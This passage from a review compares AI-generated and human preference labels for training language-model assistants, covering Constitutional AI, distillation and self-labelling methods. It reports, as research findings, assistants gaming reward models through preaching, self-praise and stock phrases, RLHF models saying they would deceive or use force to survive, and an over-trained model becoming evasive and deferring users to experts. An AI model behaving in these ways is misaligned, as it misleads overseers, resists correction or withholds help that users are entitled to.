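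These larger models came from several model families and had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. They learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. Those trained on the tiny model's labels scored about as well as those trained on human labels, and often better. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds on 100 prompts, each won about half the time.

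A small model can match or beat the labels it learned from because some of the errors in those labels are noise. One tired crowdworker may pick the wrong answer, but a model trained on tens of thousands of choices learns what they have in common. Tao and Li found that when the tiny model's choice differed from the human label, the model's choice was the better answer nearly half the time. The model had itself learned from human choices, so this result is more about using human labels efficiently than about replacing them. When GPT-4 gave the labels with only a prompt, the result was in some cases worse. The study's other limitation is that it used an automatic score and GPT-4 to judge the assistants, with no human raters.

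In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) mainly compare human and synthetic data at a fixed budget, but their largest human dataset for helpfulness (10,000 pairs) happens to be about the same size as their smallest synthetic one (about 9,800). They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. An automatic judge compared the models' answers with reference answers.

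Two of the three models became more helpful with the best human data than with synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B did better when trained on 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, than with *any* amount of synthetic data, up to about 98,000 pairs. The third model, Olmo-3-7B, did worse with the human data than it did at its best with synthetic data.

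On summarisation, by contrast, Llama did better with synthetic data. Its summaries beat the reference 72 per cent of the time after training on its best synthetic dataset, compared with 59 per cent after training on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The synthetic dataset may have been larger, but across the three models most of the improvement came from the first 5,000 or so synthetic pairs.

The two datasets differ in more than their labels, however. In the synthetic data, a model also wrote the prompts and both answers. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, and a more recent model wrote the synthetic ones. Because training began by imitating the preferred answers, better summaries would have helped even if the labels had been no better. The experiment compares whole datasets, so it cannot show how much the labels alone contributed.

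The choice of human dataset mattered just as much. Banerjee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit comment scores. Training on it made all three models worse than before. The researchers put this down partly to the labels, since people also vote for jokes and widely seen comments, and partly to the comments themselves, which do not read like an assistant's answers.

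Lee and colleagues had run into the same problem with that dataset. After they corrected for length, neither human labels nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement. Since new labels did not help, the old labels cannot be the only problem, and the comments themselves are probably also at fault. A comparison between human and AI data can therefore favour either one, depending on which human data the researchers choose.

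### Combining human and AI labels

If human and AI labels have different weaknesses, a mixture might be better than either alone. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by training one preference model on both kinds of label. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for human labels alone in the same experiment. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters who compared the two sets of summaries directly liked them equally. Banerjee and colleagues also found no benefit from mixing, but they divided a budget between the two sources rather than adding one to the other.

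Simply mixing human and AI labels can fail because it treats both as measurements of the same thing. If a model consistently overrates longer answers, even slightly, adding more of its labels reinforces this bias in the preference model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a smaller set of human labels to correct for the bias, which produced better results than simple mixing.

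In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labels the data first, and people then label a small, targeted share of the pairs. On Anthropic's dialogue data, human labels for 6 per cent of the pairs raised the preference model's accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. On summaries, human labels for 7 per cent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. These figures measure preference models, not finished assistants, and Lee and colleagues' results show that the two do not always improve together. Still, the *RLTHF* figures suggest that a modest number of well-chosen human labels can make up for weaknesses in AI labels.

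### Reasoning, medicine and languages other than English

In mathematics, human labels had a clear advantage over AI labels on one test and none on another. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to check solutions step by step, using labels that marked whether each step was correct rather than preferences. One checker learned from about 264,000 examples labelled by humans, and another from 860,000 labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024.

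In the first test, the checkers had to find the earliest mistake in a solution or confirm that there was none. Their F1 score is high only if they do well on both flawed and correct solutions. The checker trained on human labels averaged 56.5. The one trained on AI labels averaged 46.5, even though it had more than three times as many examples. It was too lenient. On problems from MATH, a standard collection, it found the first error in only 33.5 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 48.0 per cent for the checker trained on human labels, though it was slightly better at recognising correct solutions (94.8 per cent compared with 90.1).

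The human labels covered only problems from MATH, but their advantage also held on harder collections with olympiad-level problems, so the checker had evidently learned something general about errors.

In the second test, each checker chose the best of eight solutions to a problem. The chosen solution had the right final answer 64.9 per cent of the time with human labels and 65.3 per cent with AI labels. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than either, at 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach the right answer through faulty steps. A checker's score doesn't improve for detecting those faults when only final answers are counted, so weaker labels can look as good as stronger ones.

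The experiment was not fully controlled, because the two checkers learned from different solutions as well as different labels. A stronger labelling model would probably narrow the gap. Even so, the result shows that although Lee and colleagues found AI and human labels equally good for summaries and conversation, we cannot assume the same for tasks where a label must be correct and not merely agreeable.

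In medicine, the evidence is mainly about which people give the labels. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, collected 7,034 medical questions from public preference datasets and had three physicians compare each pair of answers again. The physicians agreed with the original users' choices only 60 to 64 per cent of the time. All three physicians agreed on 55.2 per cent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time on average.

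Labels that perfectly matched ordinary users' preferences would therefore often conflict with a physician's judgement, whether they came from an AI or from the users themselves. Lyu and colleagues did not train one model on physicians' labels and another on AI labels for the same answers, so their work does not show which labels would produce the better medical assistant. Lee and colleagues had already advised that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

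Controlled comparisons of AI and human labels are hard to find for languages other than English, partly because many of these languages have few human labels. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) learn from human preferences in other languages, then adapt to the target language. They report gains with as few as 100 labels in the target language. Their method reduces the number of human labels needed without using AI labels.

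*LionGuard 2* (2025) uses AI labels to train a filter for harmful content in several languages. Six people and six models labelled examples, and the developers chose the three models that agreed most with the people to label the whole training set. The filter scored an F1 of 87.8 out of 100 for Chinese, 78.4 for Malay and 66.6 for Tamil. Poor labels and the component that turns text into numbers for the filter may both have contributed to the lower scores. Replacing only that component pushed the Tamil score as low as 3.8. There is no second filter trained on human labels for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the weakness in Tamil comes from the AI labels.

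## Does the model that gives the labels depend on earlier human data?

A model whose labels train an assistant as well as human labels do may itself have learned some of its judgement from earlier human labels. The tiny labelling model in Tao and Li's experiment, for instance, had learned directly from crowdworkers' choices. How much human labelling AI feedback avoids therefore depends partly on how developers trained the labelling model.

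### The labelling models of 2022

Bai and colleagues used two models to give the labels. A pretrained model, which had never been trained on preference labels, gave the plain labels, with a few hand-written examples in its prompt. In the variant where the labeller reasons before choosing, they used the helpful-only model because it usually wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. The helpful-only model had been trained on human helpfulness labels, and it also wrote the critiques, the revisions and the ordinary helpful answers.

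Human labels still affected the plain labels indirectly. The answers in each comparison came from an assistant trained to imitate the helpful-only model's revisions. Without the helpfulness labels, the pretrained model would have compared different, and probably worse, answers.

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) argues that self-critique of this kind needs a model that has already gone through RLHF. It makes a similar point about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, so they depended indirectly on the human supervision behind those models. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to AI feedback. Until then, researchers had mostly used AI feedback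 to make models safer after RLHF, so it still depended on human preferences. On this view, Constitutional AI still needs human labels because it reuses those behind the RLHF model.

The argument is correct about the 2022 experiment, but accepting it does not increase the experiment's count of human labels. The helpful-only model seems to have learned from the same 135,296 helpfulness labels that were later used to train the preference model, so the count already includes them.

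The argument is also weaker for harm than for helpfulness. The helpful-only model was trained without harmlessness labels, yet it could find the harm in its own answer about the neighbour's wifi when told to look for it. The helpfulness labels had made the model better at following such an instruction, but its knowledge that hacking invades people's privacy must have come mostly from pretraining. Larger language models also chose the better answer more often in the 438 ranked pairs. Bai and colleagues expected models above 52 billion parameters to compete with preference models trained on human labels.

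A labelling model may also inherit the limits of the human data it learned from. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, then tested them against the majority verdict of four people. Models trained on human labels were 65.5 per cent accurate, and those trained on GPT-4o's labels were 65.2 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 68.0 per cent with labels that a pretrained Llama model had produced without human examples. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data in GPT-4o's own training may limit how well it judges helpfulness and harmlessness. The similar scores for human and GPT-4o labels are weak evidence for this, since the two sets of labels could fall short for different reasons.

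### Spreading the cost over many trainings

The best reply to the argument about reuse is that reuse produces the saving. Once people have given enough labels to train one capable model, that model can label data for any number of later training runs.

Suppose a developer trains N assistants, each with a different definition of harm, and all of them share the 135,296 helpfulness labels of 2022. Under RLHF, each assistant also needs about 44,000 harmlessness labels of its own, as many as Anthropic collected for its April 2022 paper. The average number of human training labels per assistant is then

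RLHF: 135,296 / N + 44,000

Constitutional AI: 135,296 / N

| Assistants trained | RLHF, labels per assistant | Constitutional AI, labels per assistant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179,296 | 135,296 | 25% |
| 10 | 57,530 | 13,530 | 76% |
| 100 | 45,353 | 1,353 | 97% |

If the same human labels are reused, a method that reduces human labelling by a quarter for one assistant removes almost all of it across a hundred. This supports the claim of "far fewer human labels" better than the original experiment, which trained to only one definition of harm.

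However, the calculation favours Constitutional AI because it assumes that the helpfulness labels stay useful and that every assistant needs a new definition of harm. Helpfulness labels lose value as assistants improve, and a developer who kept the old definition of harm could reuse some of the harmlessness labels under RLHF too.

It also leaves out testing, which people have to repeat for each assistant under either method. In 2022, crowdworkers made 18,409 comparisons to rank 24 snapshots, or about 770 per snapshot. At that rate, if more than about 180 assistants shared the helpfulness labels, testing each assistant would take more human choices than its share of the training labels.

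*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, is a real case of such spreading. Its developers collected no new human labels. For reinforcement learning, they scored all of the assistant's answers with an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset of human preferences, whose labels the developers used only to analyse the dataset.

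### What a stronger labelling model contributes

Giving labels is itself a form of distillation. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, explains the technical version, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gives each possible outcome a probability q and the student gives it a probability p, the loss is

−Σ q · log p = H(q) + D(q, p)

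The sum is over all outcomes. H(q) is the entropy, which measures the teacher's uncertainty, and D(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Training changes only D(q, p), which is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

The loss for soft labels in Constitutional AI has this form, with only two outcomes. In the wifi example, the label of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50, which is the lowest loss the preference model could reach. Training therefore pulls the preference model towards the labelling model's judgement, including any systematic mistakes.

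Much therefore depends on what the labelling model has learned that the assistant has not. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this by separating two roles for a strong model, a teacher that writes example answers for supervised fine-tuning and a critic that gives preference labels. Developers of many open models at the time used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic.

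The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users. They used them to fine-tune pretrained models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the teacher's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts. For the other 90 per cent, the critic chose between the teacher's answer and the fine-tuned model's, and the model then learned from these choices through DPO. In the second, the model imitated a teacher's answers to all the prompts, without DPO. The critic also judged the final test, comparing each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

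With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, AI feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better without any preference labels. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the labels added little or nothing. The same happened with Claude in place of GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues conclude that virtually all the improvement from the reinforcement step came from using a stronger model as the critic than as the teacher.

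This result is more striking because the test should have favoured AI feedback. The same model, with the same instructions, gave the training labels and judged the final answers. Yet a model trained on those labels did no better than one trained to copy the judge's own answers.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which a teacher model and a student model choose among 100 actions of different quality. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions, while another learns from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own actions. The second copy improves but remains well behind the first, because its pairs contain hardly any very good actions to learn from.

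A rough count of the information in the labels supports this. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the critic's labels for about 41,000 pairs hold at most about 5 kilobytes, or two pages of plain text. Tens of thousands of full answers from GPT-4 contain far more. Labels can still have a large effect by making some abilities that the model trained on them already has more likely to appear, but they can pass on little of a stronger model's knowledge.

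The pretrained model also matters. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on preferences between their own answers and, separately, on preferences between each other's. Mistral 7B won 71.1 per cent of its comparisons after training on its own pairs and 68.5 per cent after training on Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0 per cent with its own pairs and 47.6 per cent with Mistral 7B's. Swapping the data changed the win rate by less than 3 points, while the choice of pretrained model changed it by more than 20.

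These experiments tested general instruction-following, and the critic used no constitution. They do not show that AI labels are useless without a stronger model. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had no stronger model to copy, and Lee and colleagues improved a small model with ratings from a model of the same size. In such cases, the gain has to come from the model's ability to recognise a better answer than it usually writes. Sharma and colleagues also expect AI feedback to do better than imitation if some of the student's own answers are better than the teacher's.

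They also don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, so preference labels are an efficient use of their time. For a language model, a comparison can take more compute than writing an answer, because the model has to process two answers first. If a developer has access to a stronger model, using it only for labels may waste most of what it could contribute. Whether the stronger model supplies labels or answers, the new model depends indirectly on the human data used to train the stronger one.

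### Constitutional AI on a small model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's largest model in 2022. Zhang collected no new human labels but used two stronger models. Zhang first trained the pretrained Llama to follow instructions, using Alpaca-GPT4, a set of answers written by GPT-4. Llama then answered red-team prompts from Anthropic's published dataset, and critiqued and revised its answers using Anthropic's principles.

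Zhang collected 11,000 of these exchanges and used 10,000 to fine-tune the model. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each prompt twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. Zhang discarded the 3 per cent of cases in which GPT-4o could not decide, which left about 6,000 preference labels, and trained the final model on 5,000 of these labels using DPO.

| Test | Before Constitutional AI | After |
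|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a red-team test | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, average score out of 10 | 6.05 | 5.46 |
| First turn of the conversation | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Second turn of the conversation | 5.28 | 4.28 |

Successful attacks fell by two fifths. The average score on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test, fell by about 10 per cent. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell by 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the first.

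The small model may have become less helpful partly because nothing in its training rewarded helpfulness. Zhang describes training on red-team prompts alone, whereas Bai and colleagues kept helpfulness data in both stages. Zhang attributes the loss of helpfulness to refusals, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests.

The final model also sometimes ended an answer by wishing the user a great day and offering further help, then repeated much the same lines over and over. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the model's revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned this repetition and extended it to whole sentences.

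Zhang calls this model collapse, a term that usually refers to the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. Lambert writes that collapse mostly occurs when developers train on unfiltered, repetitive outputs from a single model. Removing duplicates, filtering for quality, using several teachers and mixing in human data largely prevent it. Zhang's revisions fit Lambert's description, and a simple filter for repeated emojis might have prevented the fault. Zhang suggests having another model, such as GPT-3.5, clean the revisions, but that model would also depend on earlier human data.

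From these results, Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability, one that appears only in larger models. The experiment cannot establish this, because it tested only one size of model and also changed the training method and data. It does show that a small model can become much less harmful with a few thousand examples, and that somebody has to check its outputs before training on them.

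Small models also differ in how well they follow revision instructions. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tests critique and revision on several of them, using prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The models were told to revise their answers into polite refusals with an explanation, but only R1-Llama, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, consistently revised blunt refusals this way.

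### Attempts to do without helpfulness labels

Bai and colleagues did not test the idea of making a pretrained model helpful without human feedback. Sun and colleagues tried it five months later, using a method called Self-Align to turn Meta's pretrained model LLaMA-65b into an assistant named Dromedary.

People supplied fewer than 300 lines of text: 195 starting prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. The pretrained model used the prompts to generate many more, then answered them with all the principles and examples in its input. In each example, an assistant noted which principles applied before answering. For a question about who would be US president in 2025, it noted the principles on helpfulness, candour and outdated knowledge.

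The researchers next fine-tuned the model on its own answers, leaving out the principles, examples and notes, so that it would behave this way without them. The answers were often too short, so they added a last step that trained the model on longer versions it had written under a special prompt. Self-Align used no preference labels, no reinforcement learning and no previously trained assistant. Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary beat Alpaca and OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 on several benchmarks, so a few hundred lines were enough to make a usable assistant by the standards of early 2023.

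In *SALMON*, the group added AI feedback for helpfulness. They started from the pretrained LLaMA-2-70b and used Self-Align for the first stage, with 6 worked examples. The resulting model compared pairs of its own answers using principles for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used these comparisons to train a reward model that takes the principles as input along with each answer, so researchers can change what it rewards by editing the principles. The two stages together used 31 principles.

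The design reduces the need for new human labels during reinforcement learning. When the assistant earned higher scores by praising its own answers, giving vague advice or adding needless examples, the researchers wrote a new principle against each behaviour.

The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 on MT-Bench. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-70b scored 6.9 after training on about 1.4 million human preferences. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers left human evaluation for later.

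Sun and colleagues list zero preference labels for Dromedary-2, but this is true only of new labels. They first trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's public dataset, to help it generalise and to prevent the assistant from exploiting it. That is more than the 135,296 human labels in the original Constitutional AI experiment. They also used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which they call synthetic, although it comes from Reddit users' votes. *SALMON* therefore shows that existing human labels can be reused to train a new assistant, but not whether the method works without human labels.

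### Labels from a pretrained model alone

Wen and colleagues came closer to removing human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. Each possible set D receives a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P(D), the program hides each label in turn, computes the probability the model assigns to it given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as A being rated above B and B above A. The number α sets the weight of P(D).

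Suppose the model labels two claims as true or false: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. If it labels the first "true", its concept of harmlessness makes "true" more probable for the second. A set of labels that fits one concept the model already has therefore scores higher than an arbitrary set.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It gives each example the label to which the model gives the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and keeps the result if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a lower-scoring result to avoid getting stuck on a set that no small change would improve.

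The researchers also tried the method on a commercial model. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, guided only by a statement that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then trained an assistant against it for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

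On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality. This is the best evidence that the helpfulness labels of 2022 are no longer necessary, though the answers were rated by the reward model for Claude 4 Opus rather than by people. That model had probably learned from human labels, which would, if anything, have favoured the assistant trained on such labels.

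Even a pretrained model may be influenced by earlier preference labels. Recent web text includes many answers from chatbots trained with RLHF, and pretraining on those answers may teach a model the behaviour that labellers rewarded.

The method also cannot find a preference that the pretrained model does not already associate with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance. A constitution could state this preference in one sentence. They therefore propose combining the method with a constitution, with people writing the principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

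*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on moral judgements. The method labelled 4,000 examples without human help. A reward model based on Mistral learned from these examples and then labelled the rest of the data. The final reward model was right in 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of cases, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

Other recent methods rely on a model's own judgement to different degrees. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model grades its own answers against a model spec, a document that sets out how it should behave, and against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the product of the two grades, so an answer that scores zero on the spec gets no reward, however well it scores on the rubric. *SIGMA* uses no separate labelling model, but the model being trained must already be able to apply a written specification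 when training begins.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calculates the reward without any judging, from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of an answer. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) states that training a model only on its own signals is often unstable and prone to drift. Its proposed method gives a small model one answer from a stronger teacher as an example of a good response, and the small model then uses that example to rank its own answers.

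*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using AI feedback for helpfulness as well as safety. The developers calibrated the reward models that supplied this feedback against human judgements, and kept the training runs short so that people could regularly evaluate the results and adjust the criteria.

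## Where do people still have to judge?

Even if a model supplied every preference label, people would still have to decide what it should reward and check what the training produced. In Constitutional AI, they start by choosing the principles.

### Principles and worked examples

Bai and colleagues chose their 32 principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They thought a larger group of stakeholders should eventually redevelop such principles and adapt them to each model's intended use. They wrote sixteen of the principles for the comparisons because the preference model's scores were more robust when the program drew a principle at random for each label than when it used the same one throughout.

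People have to test the wording of principles and look at the results, because nobody can tell from the text of a principle how well a model will generalise from it. Anthropic developed many of the principles in Claude's 2023 constitution by trial and error. One broad principle was to choose the most harmless and ethical response, with a few named things to avoid. It worked remarkably well, while much longer and more specific principles tended to work less well.

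People also choose where the principles come from. Anthropic drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but that dates from 1948 and does not cover issues such as online impersonation, so it added principles inspired by Apple's terms of service and others meant to reflect non-Western views. Anthropic acknowledged that the selection reflected its own choices.

Bai and colleagues expected that a small number of very good human demonstrations of reasoning, used as worked examples, could improve the model's critiques and comparisons. They said their goal was to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it entirely. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's newest constitution, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that such a document can also guide the people who create training data.

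### Prompts

A principle can only shape an assistant's behaviour in situations that come up during training, so somebody has to make sure that the prompts cover what the principles are about. In 2023, Anthropic trained one model on its own constitution and another on principles from members of the public, using the same prompts for both. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes this as probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. The team noticed too late to fix it.

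A later case involved the setting of the prompts rather than their topics. Nearly all the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The company later added descriptions of tools to these chats and varied the standing instructions at the start. Although the users' requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer them, the change substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests where the model acted on its own.

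### Outputs and settings

A preference model only approximates what developers want. If reinforcement learning continues for too long, the assistant learns to write answers that score well without being better. This is why the 2022 assistant began to scold users and repeat stock phrases. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the over-trained assistant rejected the idea and explained why, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. A principle that asks only for a harmless and polite answer doesn't discourage such reassurance.

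Bai and colleagues found these faults by reading answers. As one remedy, they rewrote the principles, and three of the sixteen comparison principles now include a warning against such faults. Under one of them, a response should show ethical awareness "without sounding excessively condescending, reactive, annoying or condemnatory".

They also changed a setting, the limit on the labelling model's probabilities when it reasoned in writing before choosing. The effect of the limit follows from the loss for soft labels. If the label gives the better answer a probability p, the loss is lowest when the preference model's scores for the two answers differ by

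best gap = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of 3.48 points between the two answers' scores. Limiting the probability to 0.8 reduces the gap to 1.39 points, and limiting it to 0.6 reduces it to 0.41 points, or about 70 Elo points. The label still records which answer was better, but almost nothing about how much better. The researchers had no formula for choosing the limit. They tried both and chose the tighter one, 40 to 60 per cent, because of the answers it produced.

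People who read the model's answers can also find faults that may not show in a score. In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. In its first revision, the model advises against theft as unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. In the second critique, it calls the answer perfect. In the fourth, it objects that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, probably because the program had picked the principle about children. The final revision no longer says that theft is illegal.

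In the 2023 project, early models answered the message "hey" by apologising for their previous responses, which they called inappropriate and harmful. Anthropic traced this to the preference model's training data. So much of it concerned harmlessness that the preference model rewarded harmless answers far more than helpful ones. The team used human evaluations to decide how far to reduce the weight of the harmlessness labels.

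None of this work shows up in a count of labels. A label is recorded when somebody compares two answers and chooses one, but not when a researcher reads fifty answers, decides that the assistant is preaching and adds a clause to a principle. Yet in the 2022 experiment each comparison principle guided about 11,400 labels on average, so one added clause could influence more labels than most crowdworkers gave. Bai and colleagues don't report how many answers they read or how many wordings they discarded. The work probably took few hours compared with collecting 44,000 human labels, but it was expert work, and a team has to repeat some of it whenever the model or the principles change.

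### Tests

In RLHF, crowdworkers read both answers in every pair they label, so they have a fair chance of noticing if the model starts behaving strangely. With AI labels, nobody needs to read those answers. Bai and colleagues warned that their method therefore makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. Developers have to rely on testing to catch problems that crowdworkers might have noticed while labelling.

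The usual tests show which assistant people prefer, but not whether a particular principle had its intended effect. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle. Until someone measures that, people have to judge whether a principle worked by comparing it with the model's answers.

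### One general principle or many specific ones

If every fault needs its own principle, people may have to keep writing new ones indefinitely. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single general principle could replace many specific ones.

Assistants trained by RLHF sometimes said they would use deception or force to survive. The researchers began with specific principles for five such traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; a tendency to seek risks; and insistence on a personal identity. They wrote four principles for each trait and 44 example questions in all. A pretrained model wrote many more questions, and a small helpful-only model answered each one twice. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters then chose the better answer, using one of the four principles for that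 trait.

The researchers used these labels to train a trait preference model. To test it, they used nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and at least one risky one, and counted how often the harmless answer scored higher. The trait preference model did significantly better than preference models trained on human labels. With 52 billion parameters, it could recognise a few of the simpler traits, but it needed 175 billion to do well on the rest.

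The researchers then replaced the twenty principles with nine wordings of one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In the cleanest comparison, they changed only the principles and kept the same questions and answers. The "good for humanity" preference model did slightly worse on average than the trait preference model. It did worst on personal identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity.

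The general principle also worked for ordinary harm. The researchers trained another version on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, and tested it on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. It picked the answer they had agreed on more often than a preference model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The principle was less general than it sounds. Several of the nine wordings contrast the good of humanity with the AI's own interests or desires, which points fairly directly to the traits being tested. The 97,706 questions also grew out of the 44 that people had written about the original five traits, so the prompts still contained some of the detail missing from the principles.

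Kundu and colleagues went on to train three assistants, all starting from the same partly trained helpful-only model:

| Labels behind the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| "Good for humanity" labels only | Became steadily less helpful, and evasive after about 250 training steps |
| The same, plus 97,706 human helpfulness labels | As helpful as the ordinary constitutional assistant and nearly as harmless |
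| Labels from the 2022 principles, plus the same human helpfulness labels | The ordinary constitutional assistant, used for comparison |

Both "good for humanity" assistants were much less likely than the ordinary one to express a desire for power or survival. But only the one with human helpfulness labels remained useful throughout training. The other began telling users to consult human experts, even though its starting model had already learned from human helpfulness labels. In 2023, then, the single idea of being good for humanity could replace most of the principles about harm, but not the human labels for helpfulness.

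The evasive assistant also shows why people have to choose the test. It scored as the most harmless of the three on an automatic measure of harm. But crowdworkers, whom the researchers had told to mark down evasive answers, came to rate it less harmless than the other two. A team that relied on the automatic score would have chosen the least helpful assistant.

How much people need to write depends on how much control they want. One sentence can steer a large model away from most obvious harm. More detail is worthwhile when developers want behaviour that common ideas of harm don't cover, such as how an assistant should talk about its own identity. The labelling model fills in whatever they leave out with what it learned in pretraining. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem", because a model's idea of what is good for humanity will depend on culture and is likely to vary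 with language and era.

### Principles from a thousand people

Because a few sentences can determine so much, it matters who writes them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public for principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the project.

"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform for public discussion, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

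To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

consensus(s) = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement's score is its support in one group multiplied by its support in the other, which stops a majority from outvoting a smaller group that disagrees. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 85 per cent in the other scores 0.765. One with 98 and 60 per cent scores 0.588, however much larger the first group is. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would pass.

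Turning the votes into a constitution still required human judgement. Moderators first removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and unworkable statements, which left 275. The researchers set the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Two people split the statements into ideas, and three people merged those that overlapped. They then rewrote the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each of these steps could move the principles away from what the public wanted.

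The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models and found little difference between these two. The larger gap was 22 Elo points, for harmlessness, which corresponds to raters preferring one model about 53 per cent of the time.

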